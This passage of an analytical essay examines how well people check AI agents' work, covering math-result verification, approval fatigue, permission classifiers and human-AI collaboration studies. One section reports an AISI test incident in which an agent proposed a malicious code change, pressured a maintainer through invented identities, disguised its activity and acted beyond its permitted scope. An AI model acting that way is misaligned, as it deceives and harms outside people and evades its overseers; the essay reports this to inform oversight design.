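The 50 answers that were technically correct but didn't solve the intended problem were mostly due to Aletheia choosing a different valid meaning of a technical term. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but nobody had given Aletheia those explanations. In other cases, the site or Erdős himself had left something out, which made the problem as written much easier than the one he intended.

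The team counted Aletheia's answer to Problem 654 among the 13, although the problem as stated lacked an important condition. The question is whether, in any large set of points in the plane with no four on a circle, at least one point must have almost as many different distances to the others as there are points. Aletheia correctly answered no, with a simple counterexample that puts all the points on two perpendicular lines. But Erdős had elsewhere added the condition that no three points lie on a line, which excludes the counterexample. Aletheia also tried that version and got it wrong, so the team classed its answer as a partial solution.

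Problem 75 was harder to judge. Aletheia correctly answered a nontrivial question, and the website had copied the question accurately from one of Erdős's papers. The team learned only after consulting outside experts that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper. A reviewer who checked every line of the proof and compared the problem with its source would still have accepted the answer.

An answer to the intended question may also already be known. For five of the 13 problems, Aletheia found a solution that was already in the literature. For another four, it worked out a solution itself, but people later found that the problem had already been solved. One of these four had appeared in almost the same form in a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had settled another, and the paper's authors seem not to have known that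 Erdős had asked the question.

That leaves four new solutions, two to whole problems and two to parts of problems. Some accounts give five because they use an earlier version of the paper. After that version appeared, the mathematician Wouter van Doorn pointed out that the solution to part of problem 935 used the same construction as a comment he had posted in November 2025 on the page for a closely related problem. Aletheia hadn't opened that page, so on February 5 the team reclassified the answer as an independent rediscovery. The count of new solutions was once as high as nine, and it fell because of what people found in the literature, not because of any mathematical errors.

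Feng and colleagues say the longest and hardest part of the work was this last stage, working out whether each solution was new and whether it addressed the intended problem. They judge that none of the four new results would make a research paper by itself, although the answer to problem 1051 led to one after people and AI systems generalised it. They also warn that people who argue that AI speeds up science usually present only its successes, leaving out the time spent checking wrong answers and searching for earlier work.

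### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on GitHub, with solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 mathematical problems the model had attempted. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. They rate at least three of the results at the level of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. So the release was much more important mathematically than the Erdős study, and left people far more to read.

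OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on a construction from it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, mostly to repair proofs or correct and clarify statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that one error had spread to several papers and suspected that people would find more. When manuscripts build on each other, it makes sense to check first the ones that the most others depend on.

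Nobody seems to have published a plan for dividing the reading among mathematicians. OpenAI put its own name on the manuscripts and listed no human authors, so readers had no individual author to ask about a difficult step. The company released its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. About a fifth of the results were counterexamples, which are sometimes quick to check, but checking most of the others required following a general argument.

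According to Leech and colleagues, 42 percent of the results were released with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Such a proof establishes that the formal statement is true, but a person still has to compare that statement with the original problem, and four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the two matched. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that a checked proof also doesn't show that a result is new. Most of the technically correct answers in the Erdős study failed because they didn't address the intended problem or weren't new. OpenAI's results won't necessarily fail at the same rate, because many concern famous problems that mathematicians have stated carefully and followed closely.

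*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) points out that about half the manuscripts had no verification at all when OpenAI released them. If each took three days to read, one specialist would need over four years of working time to read that half. Many people could share the work, but each manuscript probably has only a few suitable readers, and they have their own research to do. Liu's group ran its checking agent on 11 of the manuscripts and found mistakes in every one. The group built the agent itself, and a mistake can be anything from a slip to a fatal gap, so this doesn't show that the 11 results are wrong. But it suggests that the three withdrawals in the first day are a poor guide to how many errors the manuscripts contain.

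### Where the candidates were lost

| | Glasswing, by November 2 | Aletheia | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting list | 37,966 candidates | 700 problems | About 4,000 problems |
| Left after the company's own selection | All 37,966 | 212 answers | 372 problems, in 722 manuscripts |
| Checked by people | 6,376, by outside firms | 212 | Not known |
| Valid or technically correct | 6,009 | 63 | Not known |
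| Result so far | 629 patched, some without a firm's review | 13 answered the intended question, 4 of them new | 3 manuscripts withdrawn, 14 revised |

Low precision limited the results of the Erdős study. The team got through all 212 answers, and of the 200 it could grade, it rejected 187 because they were wrong or answered a different question. More readers would have finished sooner, or could have looked at some of the 488 problems that the screening removed, but they wouldn't have made the answers any better. A better agent would have helped much more. Giving Aletheia the website's definitions would have taken almost no effort and might have corrected some of the 50 answers that addressed a different question.

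In Glasswing, capacity was the limit. The firms rejected only 367 of the candidates they reviewed, and another 31,590 had not been through that review. If the unreviewed candidates are about as good as the reviewed ones, removing every false one would shorten that list by only 6 percent. They may well be worse, since Anthropic gives priority to the severe ones, but even if half were false, nearly 16,000 real bugs would remain.

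A high share of valid findings makes good use of reviewers' time, but it can add to the total work because maintainers then have more fixes to write and release. A list of 100 findings gives them 94 problems to fix if 94 percent are valid, but only 11 if 11 percent are valid, as in curl's November batch.

Most of the selection of the OpenAI manuscripts took place inside the company, where more than 3,600 problems dropped out before publication. The main problem now is a shortage of readers, and nobody can say how precise the list is until people have read more of the manuscripts. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao has warned of the same kind of overload that Thang Luong calls "proof indigestion".

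Backlogs like these seem to clear faster when the people who receive the findings are paid to deal with them. In May, Anthropic reported that companies using its product Claude Security had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, compared with the 97 patched in open-source projects. The companies used a different model and may have had easier bugs to fix, so the comparison is imperfect. But Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually wait for volunteers. It has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process reports.

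## When a person's check corrects the agent

A reviewer who stops a wrong recommendation still has to find a right one. An engineer who refuses a useless restart still has an outage to fix, and one who refuses a good fix may end up with a worse one. Let p be the share of the agent's recommendations that are right, c the catch rate, f the share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and r the chance that the reviewer finds the right answer after catching a wrong one. If every right recommendation that the reviewer rejects ends in a wrong answer, the share of right answers after the check is:

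p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × c × r

In the invented example of 200 recommendations, the careful reviewer caught 75 percent of the wrong recommendations and rejected 10 percent of the right ones. The table applies those rates to better and worse agents.

| Agent right before the check | Right after it, if r = 50% | Right after it, if r = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 87% |
| 90% | 85% | 89% |
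| 95% | 87% | 89% |

If this reviewer finds the right answer half the time, the check starts to do harm once the agent is right more than 79 percent of the time. If the reviewer always finds the right answer, that threshold rises to 88 percent. The check can still be useful above these thresholds, since stopping one disastrous action may be worth spoiling several fixes. But a reviewer who improved a weak agent's results can worsen a strong agent's results while being just as careful.

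### People and AI together

Experiments from before the current agents show the same pattern. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The pair did do better than people alone, so comparing only those two would have made the collaboration look like a success.

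Adding the AI improved on people's results when people were the better of the two, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. Pairs also tended to show losses when making decisions, and did better when creating something, such as a text. Most of the experiments used systems much weaker than today's, so the size of the average loss is a poor guide to current agents. The effect of relative skill is more likely to still hold, because it follows from the arithmetic above.

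For *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game in which the player tries to contain a wildfire. An AI agent that was much better at the game than the players removed some of the possible moves at each turn, and the player chose from the rest. People playing this way scored about 30 percent higher than people playing alone and slightly over 2 percent higher than the agent alone. The earlier experiments suggested that adding people to such a strong agent would lower its score.

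The main difference is what the person had to decide. In a typical older experiment, the AI gives its answer and the person accepts or overrules it, which requires knowing when the AI is wrong. The wildfire players didn't have to judge that. They picked the move they thought best from those the agent hadn't ruled out, which made their worst mistakes impossible. The researchers also used an algorithm that tried narrowing the choices to different degrees and moved towards the degrees that produced better scores.

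As a simplified example with one decision, suppose the agent's first choice is right 80 percent of the time, and the right choice is in its top three 96 percent of the time. A person restricted to those three beats the agent only by picking the right choice, when it is there, more than 83 percent of the time (0.80 ÷ 0.96). The person will always be wrong in the other 4 percent of cases, which is a small loss here. But the true cause was missing from more than half of the lists that Muhammad and colleagues drew up for water and building systems, so a reviewer forced to choose from those lists would be wrong more than half the time. The researchers could also tune the narrowing because the game kept score, and few incident teams have a comparable measure.

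### Facts the agent lacks

Reviewers are most useful when they know something the agent doesn't. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a Microsoft web agent of the same name that shows its plan for the user to edit, lets the user take over the browser, and asks for approval before irreversible actions. On a test that requires web searches and other tools, the agent solved 30.3 percent of the tasks alone and 51.9 percent with a user who had extra information about each task.

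Another language model simulated the user in that test. The researchers gave it the relevant facts, and it didn't get bored or distracted. The gain of almost 22 percentage points therefore indicates how much the missing facts help the agent, but not how often a real person would have them and mention them at the right moment.

Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025) had real people use *CowPilot*, a system in which the agent suggests each step on a website and the person can override it, take over and later hand back control. On five common websites, people and agent together completed 95 percent of tasks, more than in any other arrangement the researchers tried. The people carried out only 15.2 percent of the steps, but they presumably had to watch many of the others to know when to step in, so they probably saved less attention than clicking.

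*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) tested agents with both simulated and real users. When real users judged the finished work, agents that collaborated with a person beat fully autonomous ones in 86 percent of comparisons for travel plans, 74 percent for analysing tables and 66 percent for reviewing related research. The comparisons exclude tasks that the agents never finished. Travel plans may have gained the most because they depend on what the traveller wants, which only the traveller knows. Communication errors occurred in 65 percent of the cases with real users.

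Sometimes the information an agent is missing doesn't exist yet when it starts work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use Magentic-UI and found that the users' idea of a correct result was often subjective and changed as the agent worked. The researchers expect people to keep reviewing such work even as models improve, since a better model still has no access to a preference that the user hasn't formed yet.

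### Steering and correcting

In all of these studies, people could help by adding information as well as by catching mistakes. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, a much-quoted figure that also combines the two kinds of help. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for that model, finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated "but humans remain involved".

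A Chinese commentary on AI self-improvement, 虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), reports that AI completed 91.3 percent of the company's code changes as of September. Only 11.9 percent of merge requests (proposed changes to the shared code) were fully autonomous, and the other 88.1 percent needed a person. The 11.9 percent figure depends on how the company counts, because a request counted as fully autonomous if people gave fewer than three rounds of instructions.

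The 88 percent figure shows that DeepMind's engineers are still closely involved in most of the code their agents write. It doesn't show that the agents were wrong 88 percent of the time, or that people caught their errors. An engineer who asks for a feature, then a different name, then one more test has given three rounds of instructions without correcting an error. The fully autonomous requests may also include corrections, because an engineer can point out a serious bug in a single message. The share of changes in which a person corrected an error could therefore be higher or lower than 88 percent. To calculate the share of faulty changes that engineers caught, DeepMind would also need to know how many they accepted.

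*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures published by OpenAI on its own agents, which complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). These figures suggest that people have plenty to correct, but they don't show whether a person looking at a failed task would recognise the failure.

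### A way to test the claim

Recognising a failure is much easier with evidence that doesn't come from the agent's own account. In the first of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 employees of a large technology company run three tasks at once in Magentic-UI. One task was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart. A participant who also ordered garlic puffs and fries read in the agent's log that it had added three items, and believed it. Looking at the cart in the browser would have shown within seconds that it contained only two.

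That was the only wrong result in nine attempts at the pizza task. Participants working with the agent got five of ten attempts wrong when collecting every tuna appetizer from a recipe site, and ten of twelve wrong when calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent hadn't scrolled through the site's appetizer section, although its heading was visible on the screen. Participants could have stopped the agent and sent it back, but only if they noticed what it had left out.

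In the second study, the researchers tried to make errors easier to find. Another 12 people judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct, using three kinds of summary. They found the most errors with a summary built around the task's requirements, which they also liked best, fewer with one based on citations, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. The list of requirements probably helped because it gave reviewers something to compare with the answer, whereas a flowchart mainly shows that the agent followed a sensible procedure.

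For the third study, the researchers built a new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the old display, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their overall accuracy rose by only 0.18, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were also more confident in the wrong answer, by 0.85 standard deviations. All three estimates are rough because the sample was so small, but the study does not support the idea that a clearer account of the agent's work is enough to make people good at checking it.

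Outsiders often have even less evidence to check. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, only 38 percent had a stated method for checking that a result was new. When the evidence is physical, other scientists can examine it themselves. An automated laboratory called A-Lab was reported to have made dozens of inorganic compounds, but chemists later questioned how it had identified them. They could do so because a compound's structure produces a measurable pattern, which they can interpret without the laboratory's software.

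### Time to look

The faster display in the third study saved time but did not make answers more accurate, so having enough time does not guarantee a good check, though having too little can still ruin one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that when an agent communicates badly, people either put less effort into verifying its work or spend longer verifying it than the task itself would have taken. Their participants found the agent's text and screenshots repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point.

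An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, shows that a longer check can reveal more. In July 2026, the institute was comparing seven models on a simulated hacking exercise. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters for cyberattacks to see the most the models could do. On the morning of July 28, its security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and quickly found that, in one run, it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

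Over the following hours and days, staff reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, spread over ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Staff had contained the incident within the first hour, but they needed longer to find out how far it went. A reviewer who had to decide after that hour would have known about one harmful proposal and missed most of the others.

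### Freedom to refuse

One of the project's maintainers had to approve the malicious change. The agent researched the maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer still refused the change.

The invented supporters could make a refusal uncomfortable, but they had no power over the maintainer. A volunteer who runs a project can normally turn down a stranger's code without giving a reason, and if the refusal is a mistake, the project loses one contribution. The curl team had the same freedom when it rejected a fix that would have created the vulnerability it was meant to prevent. An employee who has to explain every rejection to a manager, or do the work by hand after rejecting it, faces more pressure to accept. The incident can't show how much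 difference that pressure makes, since it involved one maintainer and nobody tested the same proposal on people with less freedom to refuse.

Being free to reject an agent's recommendation doesn't help people who notice nothing wrong with it. The participants in the second display study were judging tasks that had already finished, so they had little to lose by calling an answer wrong, but they still let errors through. The maintainer was free to turn the proposal down and also noticed something wrong with it. A member of the public who also suspected the agent's code went beyond suspicion to full verification by opening it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

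### Before the error is permanent

The maintainer's refusal worked because the change was still only a proposal. After a merge, other people might have downloaded the code before anyone noticed. AISI's own staff, by contrast, learned of the agents' unsanctioned actions of July 25 to 28 only afterwards, through general security monitoring. By then the main agent had tried to send messages and files to real people. Staff could stop the runs, remove what was left on the code-sharing site GitHub and notify those affected, but they couldn't withdraw a message that someone had read. The investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

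A person who approves a plan hasn't yet seen how the agent will carry it out, so asking early isn't always better. Coding agents such as Claude Code let the user reject a plan before work begins, which can prevent a lot of wasted effort if the plan rests on a misunderstanding. But a plan to search a recipe site looks the same whether or not the agent will scroll down the page. A study by He and colleagues, cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, found that involving users in the planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately. To catch mistakes in carrying out a plan, the best time to ask is when the person can see the result but the last irreversible step hasn't happened. In the pizza task, that is after the cart is filled and before anyone pays.

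The maintainer and the member of the public prevented harm, but AISI doesn't conclude that people like them are an adequate safeguard. It judges that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" that would reliably stop a more capable agent. It also warns against reading too much into a few events under unusual test conditions. The configurations it tested are not publicly available.

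A simple calculation supports the institute's concern. If an agent made the same kind of proposal to ten projects, and each maintainer independently had a 90 percent chance of refusing it, there would be a 65 percent chance that at least one accepted it. The agent could also learn from each refusal, which would make later proposals harder to catch. AISI is now restricting what its test agents can reach on the internet and adding monitoring that can block actions during a test.

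## Why people approve wrong recommendations

The maintainer who refused the agent's malicious change had looked at it and recognised that something was wrong. A check fails if either step is missing. Some people stop looking and approve out of habit, while others look for several minutes and still miss the error. If l is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer examines, and d is the share of those that the reviewer recognises as wrong, then:

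catch rate = l × d

A reviewer who examines 15 percent of requests and recognises 90 percent of the bad ones among them catches 13.5 percent of all bad requests. Clearer requests could raise that to 15 percent at most, but examining every request would raise it to 90 percent. A reviewer who already examines every request and recognises 40 percent of the bad ones can catch more only by getting better at recognising them.

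### Approving without looking

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people handle these requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

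The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. A classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and let through only six that they had stopped. Anthropic has since replaced most approval prompts with the classifier by default. The developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

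The testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person approves one request after another. But the testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue within the session can't be the main explanation. They may already have been in the habit of approving requests. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker and less careful from the start, in which case fatigue explains less of the decline than it seems to.

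The setting probably lowered the catch rate, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose if a command deleted something. Knowing that someone was evaluating them may have raised it. Anthropic was assessing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The experiment is good evidence that a human catch rate can be very low, but 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of the rate for an engineer protecting a live database.

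Anthropic also reports that ordinary users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people aren't checking, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse. A plan gives them something to have an opinion about, such as how large a change to make. Many of the rejections probably express a preference, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how often users catch mistakes.

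Many users set up their tools so that they are asked for approval less often, or not at all. As of June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain shell commands without asking permission, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

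*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identified human review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision; a few reports involved both. For example, a prompt may show the command that runs a script but not what the script does. Users who face hundreds of prompts like that in a session learn little from reading them, so switching them off is understandable.

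### Why people stop looking

People respond less to things they see repeatedly, an effect psychologists call habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people viewing computer security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning, and fell further after that. Permission prompts look alike, so a user may recognise the box without taking in the command. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. The paper warns tool makers not to take repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust.

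Dangerous requests are also rare, and people miss rare things more often. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among pictures of other objects, a task similar to screening baggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) later found that people could still tell images with a target from those without one equally well when targets were rare, but were more inclined to answer that nothing was there.

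Some of this readiness is reasonable. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, approving a dangerous one leads to ten hours of repairs, and the user would recognise half of the dangerous prompts by examining them. Examining a prompt then saves 0.001 × 0.5 × 10 hours on average, or 18 seconds, so a user who spends 30 seconds on each one loses time overall. If the repairs would take 1,000 hours, spending up to half an hour on every prompt would be worthwhile. Users have trouble judging how long to spend because a prompt that could lead to 1,000 hours of repairs looks much like one that could lead to ten.

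A browser game offers rough evidence of how well people catch threats when threats are common. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays in which people approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34 percent of the commands were threats, and players caught two thirds of them, compared with 13.6 percent in Anthropic's experiment. We would expect this difference if people miss more threats when threats are rare, but the players also knew they were looking for threats and had no other work to do. Their vigilance also led to false alarms, and only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

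Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice with too little checking, affects even people who have the right information in front of them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without one. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though they had learned that the gauges were always correct. Someone using a coding agent that has been right all morning is in a similar position.

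*Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1988) found that people who are short of time first work faster, and under more severe pressure consider only part of the information and switch to simpler rules. "It worked last time" is one such rule. One of the 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless."

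People are also less likely to act when they think someone else will. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané had students overhear what sounded like a seizure over an intercom. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before it ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening. Similarly, a user who approves an agent's command may count on a code review or an automated test to catch any mistake, while the later reviewer assumes that the user has read it. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with agents. But in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to report and to follow its wrong advice.

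### What gets people to look again

The best-tested remedies come from work on warnings and visual search. Anderson and colleagues designed a warning that looked different each time, and people's responses to it declined much more slowly than their responses to an unchanging one. Users could still get used to the variation over months, and changing how a prompt looks doesn't make the command in it any easier to understand.

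Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to make people more cautious when targets were rare, and most failed. The one that worked was to give people short practice periods in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they had been right. They then stayed more alert when targets became rare again. An organisation could do something similar by placing known errors among an agent's requests, and could also measure what share of them reviewers catch.

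For agents, the remedy with the most evidence is to ask people for approval less often and let the classifier handle the rest. That evidence is the classifier's catch rate, and it's still unclear whether people pay more attention to the requests that remain. A study of medical reminders suggests they might. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that clinicians became about 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during the same patient visit. Their response to newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time, which suggests that too many alerts at once did more harm than months of exposure. But if the remaining requests are nearly always harmless, people may keep approving them automatically.

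Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shorter shifts, which should help when people become less alert during a session. In Anthropic's experiment, though, a break that restored people's initial alertness would have raised the catch rate only from 5 to 17 percent.

### Looking and still missing the error

In their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the supplied checks, which alerted the person to the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers had told the participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

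In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. A careful reader could also find the error in the code.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were usable results, or 39 percent. The researchers traced how each check ended.

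| What the person did | Number of silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Found the defect with a relevant test and fixed it | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

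People did more than the minimum in 65 of the 71 cases (92 percent) and fixed the defect in 43 percent of those, so more diligence alone could have helped only a little. The most common failure was relying on a general check, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" the code without saying what for. Like the first five observations in the ticket example, these checks could give the same result whether the code was right or wrong. One participant ran the tests and the required check and reported, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

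Participants were usually confident about the code they got wrong. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, and their average confidence was nearly as high as when they succeeded. A manager who asks reviewers how sure they are would learn very little about whether they are right. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost one point more thorough on the one they caught.

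Successful checks took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for failed ones, though some of that time was spent on repairs. Reviewers who succeeded spent 62 percent of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43 percent for those who failed. An employer who measured activity by keystrokes might rank the better reviewers lower.

These were short exercises with planted defects, and the success rate ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on the billing task. A different set of defects could have given a very different average. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar problem in their three studies at Microsoft Research, where people checked a web agent's work instead of code. In six of the twelve attempts in the first study, the agent couldn't find the aquarium's youth ticket price and made up an estimate. Three participants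 noticed, but none of them arrived at the correct saving.

In the second study, which compared three summaries, people recognised 39 percent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with citations and 65 percent with the list of requirements. The tasks differed between summaries, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Even with the list of requirements, people missed about a third of the wrong answers, although judging the answers was their only task at the time.

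In the third study, 12 people judged 48 answers with the old display and 48 with the new one. They were right 35 times with the old display and 37 times with the new one. The published averages imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the improvement came entirely from no longer rejecting correct answers. With the new display, they took an average of 230 seconds to recognise an error, compared with 271 with the old. They were also more confident when they missed an error, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old.

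The green check marks in the new display may explain some of that confidence. They appeared beside each requirement listed as met in the agent's trace, even if the trace was wrong. Reviewers who went down the list were therefore partly relying on the agent's own assessment to check its work.

A trace often contains the evidence needed to find a mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a Claude model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 percent of them, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. The typical error appeared less than a fifth of the way through the run, so a person who reads only the final summary and the last few steps would probably miss it.

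### Why a reasonable process seems to prove the answer

Participants in the Microsoft studies who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One believed the result because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical." It is natural to judge a colleague this way, because a person who describes a careful method has usually followed it, and someone who doesn't understand a problem often can't describe a good method.

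An agent can produce a sensible plan whether or not it carries the plan out correctly. Suppose an agent is right 60 percent of the time, and its process looks reasonable in 95 percent of the runs where it is right and 90 percent of those where it is wrong. The chance that an answer with a reasonable process is right is then:

(0.60 × 0.95) ÷ (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.90) = 61 percent

The reviewer has learned almost nothing from the plausible trace about whether the answer is right. A test that right answers passed as often as they come with a plausible trace, but that wrong answers passed only 10 percent of the time, would raise the chance that the answer is right to 93 percent. The value of a plausible trace as evidence depends on how often wrong answers come with one too, and a reviewer can't learn that from reading a single trace.

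A summary of a process also leaves out the details where mistakes happen. In the aquarium task, finding the ticket prices, multiplying by four visits and comparing the total with the annual pass was a good plan, but the agent had estimated one of the prices and got it wrong. A flowchart of the steps would look the same with the real price. Reading the process is still useful, because an unreasonable process is a good reason to reject an answer, and some participants found errors by noticing a missing step.

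Participants also tended to check whatever was easiest to confirm. Many redid the arithmetic or compared the screenshots with the agent's text, found no mistakes there, and missed an error elsewhere. Each successful check probably added to their confidence, although correct arithmetic is little evidence that the agent searched the right page. Supporting evidence had a similar effect. One participant accepted a wrong answer because there was evidence for every criterion they could think of, but they had missed a criterion.

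Experienced professionals are open to the same influence when a question has no single right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), 50 specialists in causal analysis used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They faced four choices of method, each with two defensible options. One choice was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

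The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

Both options were reasonable, so the analysts weren't wrong to follow the agent, and they may have found its arguments convincing. We can't tell from the trial how many would have followed a bad recommendation. But it shows that a reviewer's written reasons are weak evidence of independent judgement, because the reasons may have come from the agent. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This is a minor weakness given how large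 the effect is.

### What helps people recognise errors

The new display in the Microsoft studies didn't help people find more errors, but feedback helped in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had worked. They fixed 51 percent of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28 percent in the first. Their confidence hardly changed, and they did extra checks just as often as before, but more of those checks were relevant and they understood the results better.

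Every participant received the feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The result is still encouraging, because the part of the check that improved was the part that had failed most often. In ordinary work, though, people seldom learn that they approved a wrong recommendation, so they get little of this feedback.

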